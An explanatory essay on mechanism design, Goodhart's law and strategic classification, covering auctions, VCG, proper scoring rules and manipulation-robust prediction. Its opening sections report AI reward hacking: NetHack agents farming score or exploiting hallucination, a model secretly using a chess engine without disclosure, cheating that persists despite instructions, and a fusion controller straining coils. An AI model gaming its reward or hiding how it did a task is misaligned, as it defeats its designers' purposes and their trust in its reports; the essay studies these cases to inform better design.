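# Mechanism Design and Decision Design as Ways to Make Objectives Harder to Game

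## What gaming an objective means and what a designer can change

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still bring about the result the rule-writer wants. Its methods matter to anyone who sets an objective for others, such as a regulator, an employer, a school district or a company that trains AI models. Whoever sets the rules is the designer, and whoever acts under them is the agent. Contract theory, which studies agreements between the two, calls the designer the "principal". Designers reward what they can observe, which is seldom exactly what they want. An agent, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, may therefore game the objective, which means doing well by its stated terms in a way that does not serve its purpose.

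A city pays a road contractor a reward of $60 for every pothole the contractor reports as filled. The city's goal is streets that people can use without damage for years, at a bearable cost. Its measure, the observable quantity that determines the reward, is the number of reports. Many writers call a measure a proxy because it stands in for the goal. The contractor's possible actions include digging out the hole and packing it with hot asphalt, dropping a shovelful of cold mix on top, or filing the same report twice.

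Suppose a lasting repair costs the contractor $50, while a cold patch costs $15 and breaks up after six months. Over two years, the contractor makes a profit of $10 from the lasting repair, or $180 from patching the same hole four times and filing a true report each time. With the patches, the city pays $240 for a hole it could have closed for $60.

Paying directly for a goal such as good streets is difficult because results often appear too late or too rarely to guide anyone's work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes this problem in NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. AI players win so rarely that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition,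 many high-scoring players stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The goal may also be unclear. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) points out that a committee whose members want incompatible things may have no coherent goal for any measure to capture. For example, a council of cyclists, hauliers and treasurers might well disagree about what a good street is.

A recent case from OpenAI has the same parts as the pothole contract. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company wanted to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The goal was a playful, bookish style, and the measure was the scorer's grade. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited, the scorer tended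 to give higher grades to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Training therefore made the model mention these creatures more often. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, partly because later training used text that models had written. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its coding version needed a written instruction to reduce mentions of goblins.

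Nobody in that story set out to cheat, and gaming does not require intent. It does require behavior that falls short of the designer's purpose, and designers often state that purpose incompletely. Gaming by AI systems is usually called reward hacking. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a chess task described as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final output. When the task defined ability as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but some apparent cheating may well be a convenient reading of an ambiguous instruction.

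Plain instructions do not always reduce gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces 2025 results from METR, an evaluation group, in which gaming occurred in 80% of runs on one task. The rate stayed at 80% when the testers added "Please do not cheat" and reached 95% when they asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. Cheating rates vary widely among current models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates on the same test from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

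### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. He claimed that a pattern found in past data will usually break down once the authorities rely on it "for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have had the idea before Goodhart, focused on how people corrupt an indicator because decisions depend on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan combines.

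Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. If the measure is M = G + e, where G is the value of the goal and e is the error, then picking the cases with the highest M favors high values of both G and e. If G and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_G² and σ_e², a case that scores d above average on the measure is expected to be only d × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²) above average on the goal. When the variances are equal, half of the lead is expected to be luck. The contractor's crew with the highest count this month probably worked hard, but it probably also happened to get a district full of small, easy holes. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it, though a better measure makes it smaller.

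Extremal Goodhart arises when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. The designer may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A street where the contractor fills three holes a year is being looked after, but a street with forty has a failed roadbed, and the fortieth patch is worth almost nothing. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in AI, in which an OpenAI team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a scorer for positive sentiment, and the model's stories drifted towards a wedding party from every prompt the team tried.

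In causal Goodhart, the designer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim gives the example of students at the front of a classroom, who tend to get better grades. A teacher who moves the weakest students forward will probably find that the pattern disappears, because sitting in front did not cause the better grades. Similarly, the city might notice that well-run districts report many repairs and order the contractor to log every shovel-load as a separate repair. The number of reported repairs would rise without any improvement in the streets.

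Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Sometimes that party exploits a measure the designer already planned to use. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the designer selects cases by a measure M = G + X, where G is her goal and X is an error, assumed here to average zero. The agent knows this and favours cases in which the product of X and its own goal is high. Across all cases, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But the designer keeps only cases with high M, where X is mostly positive, so her selection promotes the agent's goal.

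In other cases the designer's reward itself creates the motive. This is called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Another example is a contractor who breaks up sound asphalt at night to be paid for filling it in the morning.

The mechanisms often occur together, and a designer who blames everything on an adversary will misread her results. The goblin case looks mostly regressional and extremal, because training selected for the grade, and therefore for the grader's error, and kept doing so until users noticed. Mechanism design deals mainly with the adversarial kind. Even with an honest contractor, the city would still have a noisy measure and some streets where the old relationship between the measure and the goal fails.

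### Mechanisms and decision design

A mechanism is a set of rules specifying what each participant may report or do, and what outcome and payments follow from every combination of their choices. "Report a filled hole, receive $60" is a mechanism, and so is an auction in which five firms bid for the work. Ordinary game theory takes the rules as given and predicts what players will do, while mechanism design starts from the result the designer wants and looks for rules that would lead players to it.

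"Decision design" has no settled meaning. Here it means choosing how information becomes a decision: which data count and with what weight, which options the decision-maker may choose, who decides and when. The city could leave the $60 unchanged but ignore a second report from the same spot within a year, give drivers' complaints more weight than the contractor's own reports, or have an engineer approve the invoices. Decision design overlaps with mechanism design because any change in how the city uses reports also changes which reports are worth filing.

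Manheim's remedies draw on both. The city can combine several measures that work against one another, such as repairs, complaints and a survey of smoothness. It can keep the measure secret, randomise the weights, or choose the measure after the contractor has finished the work. It can add human judgement, or stop measuring. It can also pay for reaching a standard and nothing extra for exceeding it, which removes the pressure towards extremes. These remedies have drawbacks. Secrecy damages trust, and choosing the measure afterwards lets officials favour their friends.

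Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining before launch how one would cheat. An afternoon of this would probably have exposed the cold patch. But if the city writes a clause against every trick it can imagine, it ends up dictating the contractor's methods and ruling out better ones the contractor might have found.

### Three things a designer may not know

The right remedy depends on whether the designer is missing a fact the agent knows, an action the agent can take, or an outcome nobody has listed.

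The contractor knows that a lasting repair costs $50, but the city does not. Economists call this private information. If the city asks, the contractor will say $80. The city already knows what to ask and only needs to give the contractor a reason to answer honestly. It could invite several firms to bid a price per lasting repair, hire the lowest bidder and pay that firm the second-lowest price. A firm's bid then determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so a firm that does not collude with the others gains nothing by overstating its cost.

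That auction does nothing about cold mix. The city might know the contractor's costs exactly and still not know all the ways to get a hole reported as repaired. Banning tricks stops only the tricks on the list. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who trained an AI player to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in NetHack, and measured an unprecedented success rate of 40%. The player had actually stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make monsters take on random appearances. When a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success, a trick that earlier algorithms had never found.

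When the designer does not know what actions the agent can take, she wants a reward that leaves her reasonably well off whatever the agent does. For example, the city could pay the contractor a share of any fall in its total bill for road repairs and damaged wheels. The city would then save money no matter how the contractor lowered the bill. This works only if the bill tracks the city's goal closely enough.

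Now suppose the patching compound washes into the storm drains and kills the fish in the river. Neither side had thought of this when they signed. This is called unawareness, and it differs from being unsure whether a known risk will occur. Paying the contractor to be honest about costs would not have revealed the danger, because the contractor didn't know about it, and the road bill does not include the harm to the fish. It helps the city if the contract sets out who decides what to do when something unforeseen happens, for example by giving the city a right to suspend the work or by coming up for renewal every year. A right like this would not have helped the city learn what a repair costs.

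A milder case occurred at an experimental fusion reactor. Dharna and colleagues report that an AI controller held the plasma steady by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No human engineer would have used the coils that way, so nobody had written a rule against it, but the physicists recognized the danger as soon as they saw it. Because the team had kept the power to change the rules, it was able to remove those coils from the controller's options and retrain the controller.

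### Five views

Five views of the designer's task follow from these difficulties. Some people would write rules under which each participant does best by telling the truth. Others expect participants to manipulate what they report, so they build the decision rule around the data participants will actually send. Advocates of weak incentives warn that a strong reward for what the city counts draws effort away from what it does not count, such as clearing the drains. Those who worry most about unknown actions look for the reward that guarantees the designer the highest minimum payoff across every case she considers possible. A fifth group would keep the objective open to revision and focuses on who has the right to change it.

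The papers disagree most about whether a contract can cover an outcome nobody listed, and whether payment can induce participants to reveal it. They also disagree about whether people respond to incentives as the designs assume, whether detailed rules are harder to game than simple ones, and whether tools made for people and firms work on trained AI systems.

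## The case for rules under which honesty is the best strategy

Market designers take self-interest as given. If a contractor lies about its costs, they look for the rule that made the lie profitable and try to replace it with one under which honesty is at least as profitable. This approach grew out of a dispute about socialism. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single person or office knows what everyone wants and can produce, so economic institutions have to communicate that knowledge. Leonid Hurwicz expressed the idea mathematically, treating an institution as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In 1972 he asked whether participants would want to send true messages. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*,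 calls this the pivotal moment. Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Hurwicz and Eric Maskin for the theory that followed.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting honestly and acting obediently is each participant's best choice when it expects the others to do the same. It is strategyproof if honest reporting is best whatever the others do. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve, but participants don't have to guess what anyone else will do.

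### The second-price auction

Suppose the city wants to sell an old road roller. The roller is worth $10,000 to firm A, $8,000 to firm B and $5,000 to firm C, and each firm knows only its own value. The firms hand in sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the roller but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey proposed this rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). The table shows the results of several bids by A or B when the other two firms bid their true values.

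| Firm | Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value $10,000) | $10,000 (honest) | Wins, pays $8,000 | $2,000 |
| A | $12,000 | Wins, pays $8,000 | $2,000 |
| A | $9,000 | Wins, pays $8,000 | $2,000 |
| A | $7,000 | Loses to B | $0 |
| B (value $8,000) | $8,000 (honest) | Loses to A | $0 |
| B | $6,000 | Loses to A | $0 |
| B | $9,000 | Loses to A | $0 |
| B | $11,000 | Wins, pays $10,000 | −$2,000 |

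The same reasoning covers every possible bid. Let h be the highest bid from anyone else. A firm that wins pays h, so it wants to win if the roller is worth more than h to it and lose if the roller is worth less. Bidding its true value ensures both. A higher bid changes the result only when h is above the firm's value, and then the firm wins at a loss. A lower bid changes the result only when h is below the firm's value, and then the firm misses a bargain. None of this depends on how the others chose their bids, so the auction is strategyproof.

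If the winner paid its own bid instead, A would want to bid just over $8,000 and would have to guess B's value to do so. Vickrey worked out the case in which each of N bidders independently draws a value from the same range, starting at zero, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, or two-thirds if there are three bidders. The seller receives the same price on average as under the second-price rule. But when bidders differ in what they are likely to pay, the object may go to a bidder other than the one who values it most. Bidders also spend time and money estimating what their rivals will do, which is unnecessary under the second-price rule. Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid, and found that bidders would then bid more than their values.

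### Paying for harm to others

The $8,000 that A pays is what the roller would have been worth to B, the firm that goes without it. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the same principle for public projects in the early 1970s, and the general version is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Ausubel and Milgrom set it out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Each participant m reports a value v_m(x) for every possible outcome x. The designer chooses the outcome x* with the highest total reported value. Participant n then pays

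p_n = max_x Σ_{m≠n} v_m(x) − Σ_{m≠n} v_m(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without n, and the second is what they get with n, so the difference is the harm n does to them.

Suppose the city also sells a paving machine, worth $7,000 to A, $3,000 to B and $4,000 to C, and each firm has room for only one machine. Total value is highest, at $15,000, when B gets the roller and A gets the paver. B pays $7,000, because without B, A would have gotten the roller instead of the paver, a gain of $3,000, and C would have gotten the paver, a gain of $4,000. A pays $4,000, because without A the paver would have gone to C, and this leaves A a profit of $3,000. If A falsely claimed that the roller was worth $20,000, it would get the roller but pay $8,000, and its profit would fall to $2,000.

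Under this formula, honesty is n's best strategy. After payment, n's gain is its true value for x* plus everyone else's reported value for x*, minus a number that n cannot affect. If n reports honestly, the designer chooses x* to maximise the sum of the first two terms. A lie cannot lead her to a better outcome for n, and often leads her to a worse one.

This result is attractive to anyone worried about gaming because the designer doesn't need to know the firms' values or their beliefs about one another. A small firm with no strategist also does as well by bidding honestly as it could by scheming.

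### The revelation principle

The city could have sold its machines in many other ways, such as three rounds of bidding, private haggling or a price that falls every hour until somebody accepts it. A designer looking for the best rule does not need to examine them all, because of the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s. If participants reach a result in an equilibrium of any mechanism, the designer can get the same result with an incentive-compatible mechanism that simply asks each participant for its private information.

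To see why, take the auction in which winners pay their own bids and each of three firms bids two-thirds of its value. Suppose each firm instead tells a clerk its value, and the clerk bids two-thirds of that figure on the firm's behalf. If A reports its true value of $10,000, the clerk bids $6,667. A could do better by reporting $9,000 only if a bid of $6,000 would have been better in the original auction, but $6,667 was already its best bid there. So A has no reason to lie to the clerk, and the result is the same as before.

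The same proof works for any other mechanism, because the clerk can carry out whatever strategy each participant would have used. Myerson extended it to hidden actions, such as how carefully a contractor packs a hole. The clerk then also recommends to each participant the action they would have chosen anyway. If contractors would have used cold patch under the original contract, the clerk recommends cold patch, so the principle does not make anyone behave better.

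Under the revelation principle, if a result can't be reached by a mechanism that makes honesty and obedience the best strategy, no other mechanism can reach it either. The designer can therefore ignore the number of rounds, the form of the bids and the ways of bluffing. She can write the requirements for honesty and obedience as inequalities, one for each lie or act of disobedience that might tempt someone, and look for the rule that satisfies them and best serves her goal.

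Myerson gives an example of a trading plan that rewards lying. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, with each value equally likely and known only to its owner. A mediator asks both for their values and has them trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's reported value is higher. A seller whose true value is $0 earns $30 on average by reporting it honestly, since the price is $10 half the time and $50 the other half. The same seller earns $45 on average by claiming $80, since the object sells for $90 half the time and doesn't sell otherwise.

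The mediator can fix this by making the lie riskier and less profitable. When only one side reports the value that makes a trade harder ($80 for the seller, $20 for the buyer), the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price equal to that value. A seller with a true value of $0 now earns $33.33 on average whether they lie or not. But one time in twelve, the buyer and seller don't trade even though both would gain. No incentive-compatible plan that treats buyer and seller alike makes trade more likely.

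Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this in 1983. Kellogg Insight's *Nobel Designs* (2007) applies it to a railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. Either side could prevent the damage, and ideally the one with the lower cost would. But if each side knows only its own cost, participation is voluntary, and no outsider puts in money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee this result.

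The revelation principle also doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach. Honesty may be only one of several, and everyone may be worse off in the others. Maskin worked out when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. His main condition is that the designer's goal must keep selecting an outcome when people's preferences change, as long as that outcome has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking. With at least three participants, this condition is enough if the goal also selects any outcome that all but one of them rank first.

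### Paying for honest forecasts

Nobody can check afterwards what a roller was worth to firm A, but the designer can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a score that would give them no reason to make that calculation.

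For a single yes-or-no event, the quadratic or Brier score is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 70% chance that a repaired street will survive the winter. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when p = q.

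Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the engineer would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

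Brier tested his score on ten real forecasts of rain, using a version that adds the errors for rain and no rain and so runs from 0 to 2. The forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have received a worse score of 0.42. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This score is also strictly proper and is widely used to train statistical and AI models.

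The incentive to be honest is weak close to the truth. Reporting 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the engineer's expected penalty, so a wish to please her boss could easily outweigh it. The forecaster must also have no influence over the event. A contractor who forecasts the survival of its own repair could predict failure with certainty, wreck the repair and earn a perfect score. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper scores are poor at judging forecasts of extreme events, because a forecast can score almost as well as the true distribution while being badly wrong about its extremes. Different proper scores may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the designer still has to decide which errors matter most to her.

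### Limits within the theory

Auctions and scoring rules use payments or penalties to make honesty worthwhile, but voting usually has neither. Suppose nine councillors choose between resurfacing a street, adding a cycle lane and adding a bus lane, and the option with the most votes wins. Four prefer resurfacing, three prefer the cycle lane, and two prefer the bus lane with the cycle lane as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, resurfacing wins. If the two bus lane supporters vote for the cycle lane instead, it wins five to four, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

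Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance can be manipulated by voters who misreport their preferences, and Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship, in which one chosen voter always gets her favourite. Other strategyproof rules for more than two outcomes therefore need some restriction on what people might want. For example, VCG assumes that each participant's gain is its value for the outcome minus its payment, and that it can afford any payment. School-choice systems commonly assume that families care only about their own child's place.

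Even where its assumptions hold, VCG is strategyproof only against a participant acting alone. If firm A pays B to stay out of the roller auction, A wins at $5,000 instead of $8,000, and the two can share the $3,000 saved. Vickrey also warned that a seller who saw the bids could add a fake bid just below the highest, and suggested that a trusted third party hold the bids.

Collusion can be much more damaging when several items are for sale. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two radio licences in which one company will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two smaller companies value one licence each at $0.5 billion, so they ought to lose. But if each bids $2 billion, both win and neither pays anything. Removing either one alone would leave the remaining bidders no better off, so the formula charges them nothing, even though together they have pushed out a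 company willing to pay $2 billion. A single company could do the same by entering under two names.

These problems disappear if every bidder treats the licences as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces its demand for another. Otherwise they are hard to fix without giving up one of VCG's advantages, because under weak assumptions it is the only mechanism that has bidders report their values directly, is strategyproof, always selects the outcome with the highest total value, and involves no payments to or from losing bidders. Ausubel and Milgrom report that the general form of VCG remains largely unused, and they consider the risk of very low revenue a decisive objection in most cases.

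VCG payments may also fail to cover the cost of a project. Suppose a storm drain costs $300,000 and three streets value it at $150,000, $120,000 and $100,000. In the simplest version of the Clarke-Groves scheme, the city builds the drain if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each street pays the cost minus the total the others reported. The streets would pay $80,000, $50,000 and $30,000. None of them can lower its bill by lying, but the payments add up to only $160,000, which leaves the city $140,000 short. Other versions collect too much money, and handing the surplus back would give participants a reason to lie.

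A designer who settles for incentive compatibility instead of strategyproofness can balance the budget, but some people would then rather not take part. If everyone must agree before work starts, the chance of funding a public project falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may help explain why French villages, which required unanimous consent, drained their marshes much later than English ones.

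All of these results also require the designer to list the possible outcomes and the preferences people might have over them. Myerson's mediator knows that the object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller. A forecaster needs a named event to forecast, and the VCG formula adds up values for the listed outcomes. Some economists have asked whether similar payments could persuade participants to add outcomes to the list. If harm to the fish in the river is not on the list, even honest bids for the pothole contract would leave them unprotected.

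## The case for decision rules that allow for manipulation

Unlike auctioneers, many designers cannot use payments to make honesty worthwhile. A bank scoring loan applicants, a search engine ranking websites and a city choosing contractors from inspection scores all want to base their decisions on a quality they cannot observe, but they must rely on data that people can alter. Some economists and computer scientists accept that people will alter it. They choose the rule that will work best on the data people produce once they know the rule, even if another rule fits the existing data better.

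### A game in which the designer moves first

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. The designer first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then decides whether to spend money or effort changing their data to be accepted. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and has to stick to that move. The first player does best by working backwards from how the others will respond.

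Suppose the city wants to hire every road firm whose work deserves at least 70 points out of 100, and being hired is worth $3,000 to a firm. A firm can raise its inspection score without doing better work by resealing the stretches that inspectors usually visit. This costs $300 a point, so a firm will buy at most ten points. If the pass mark is 70, every firm that deserves 60 or more gets in. If the city raises the mark to 80, only firms that deserve at least 70 can reach it for $3,000 or less, so the city hires exactly the firms it wanted.

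The higher mark is hard on good firms, since a firm that deserves 70 has to spend its whole $3,000 on sealant. But the city couldn't get the same result with honest data. If it hired every firm with a score of 70, a firm that deserved 65 would pay $1,500 for five more points and collect $3,000. The revelation principle, under which honest reporting can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves, therefore fails here. Its proof assumes that lying costs nothing, but here the cost of changing the data keeps weak firms out. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) point out in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the principle can fail in settings like this.

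Raising the mark works because every firm pays the same price per point. Suppose half the firms can reseal for $150 a point, so they will buy up to 20 points. With a mark of 80, these firms get in if they deserve at least 60. Raising the mark to 90 means they need to deserve 70, but the other firms then need to deserve 80. No single pass mark selects the right firms from both groups.

Hardt and his co-authors also showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. But they found a fast method for certain cost functions.

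### Why a flatter rule does better

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies what a designer should do when some agents are better at gaming than others. Each agent has a natural action η, the data it would produce if nothing depended on the data, and a gaming ability γ, which determines how far it shifts the data when there is something to gain. The designer sees only the resulting data x and makes a decision y = βx + β₀. For example, y could be the amount of work the city gives a firm, and β the extra work for each extra point of its score. The designer wants y to match η, and her loss is the average of (y − η)².

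The agent wants a high y but pays (x − η)²/(2mγ) to shift its data, where m is how easy the data are to manipulate in general. One more unit of x gains the agent β and costs it (x − η)/(mγ). It stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = η + mβγ.

The data therefore mix quality with gaming ability, and people game the data more when the decision depends more on them. If everyone had the same gaming ability γ, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score. The city in effect did this when it moved the pass mark.

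In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The error y − η is then −(1 − β)η + β²γ + β₀. The designer can set β₀ so that the errors average zero, which leaves a loss of

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term comes from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second comes from gaming.

A naive designer fits her rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game it. In those data x equals η, so she sets β = 1. Once agents respond, her loss is 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. She might then collect new data and refit the rule. When agents are responding to a slope of β, the slope that best fits their data is 1/(1 + β²), so repeated refitting moves β from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, then to 0.61, and eventually to 0.68. This is a fixed point, meaning that refitting no longer changes the rule, and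 the loss there is 0.32.

She can do better by minimising L directly. The loss is smallest when 2β³ + β = 1, which gives a slope of about 0.59 and a loss of 0.29. The table splits each loss into the part due to information missing from the data and the part due to her not making the best use of the data.

| Rule | Slope β | Loss from uninformative data | Loss from poor use of data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
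| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point, the designer is already making the best possible use of the data, so a slightly lower slope would barely worsen her decisions if the data stayed the same. But even this small change reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best slope is lower than that of any fixed point with a positive slope.

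The gain is modest in this example but can be much larger when the people who are best at gaming have the lowest quality, as might happen with online sellers who buy fake reviews for bad products. In an extreme case, a fixed point does hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. In such cases the best slope can be higher than the naive one, though still lower than the fixed point.

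Commitment is difficult because the designer can see that she is underusing her data. When agents respond to a slope of 0.59, the slope that best fits their data is 0.74. If she switched to it without warning, her loss would fall to 0.26. Any analyst of the city's records would report that it gave inspection scores too little weight. But if the city follows this advice, firms will start to respond to the steeper rule, and repeated refitting will bring the slope back to 0.68. Competition also makes commitment difficult. A bank that gives credit scores less weight than the evidence supports is at a disadvantage, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that flattening the rule across a whole market might require government intervention.

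Repeatedly refitting a rule as people adapt to it doesn't always converge. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people changed their behavior in response. Repeated refitting alternated between two bad rules and was still alternating after a thousand rounds. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of about 7, both on the original data and in use.

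The advice to flatten the rule assumes that the designer cares about natural quality and gets nothing useful from gaming. A college might want students who are good at preparing for tests, because that skill could help them in later courses. If it cares enough about that skill, Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse.

### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

To apply this idea, a designer needs to know how easily people can change each kind of data. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi, described in a paper accepted by the American Economic Review. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend someone based on how they use their phone. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan.

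The researchers built an app called Smart Sensing and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Financial regulations did not allow the researchers to make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

In some weeks participants received a flat payment and used their phones as usual. The researchers used these weeks to measure natural behaviour and how it was related to characteristics such as income. In other weeks the app offered each participant a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. A few offers deducted money instead. The researchers assigned the offers at random, so they could compare behaviour with and without each payment and estimate how hard each behaviour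 was to change.

The model is close to Frankel and Kartik's. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, a person with natural behaviour x and gaming ability γ will do x + γβ/c, where c is the cost of manipulating that behaviour. The estimates imply that a person with a γ of 1 would send about 29 more texts a week if paid one cent per text, but make only about two more calls if paid one cent per call. Calls received were harder to change than calls made, and average call length hardly responded to payment. The 10% of people who were best at gaming found it at least twice as easy as the worst 10%.

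The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict a characteristic y. The standard kind used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. With a single behaviour, the adjusted kind chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²,

so it fits the behaviour that the rule itself is expected to cause. Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that people could read it on a small screen.

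The adjusted rule for income relied more than the standard rule on calls, which were harder to manipulate. The standard rule added about 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The adjusted rule still added 0.54 for each call, but it cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11, gave no weight to texts received, and deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

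In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn them. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristic, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

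| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody changed their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error with the formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error with the formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

With the formula disclosed, the adjusted rules had 11% lower error than the standard rules (p = 0.021). Disclosing a standard rule raised its error by 23%, but switching to an adjusted rule at the same time limited the rise to 9.3%. For income alone, the error was $3.48 with the adjusted rule and $3.68 with the standard rule, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

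This is good evidence that allowing for manipulation can help, but the size of the benefit may not carry over to other settings. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose the characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, which was not a criterion in their original plan. They warn that these characteristics may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Some were themselves phone habits, such as the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even without gaming, the rules for these two characteristics could hardly have done better than paying everyone the same amount.

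The cost model also overestimated the standard rules' error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It was better at ranking rules than at predicting their exact errors, and the appendix suggests that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate. If so, rough cost estimates might be good enough.

In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, leaving out easily manipulated behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, because behaviour that people can change may still be informative. It can even make sense to give an easily manipulated behaviour more weight when the people who find gaming easy are the ones the designer wants to select.

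### Hiding or randomising the rule

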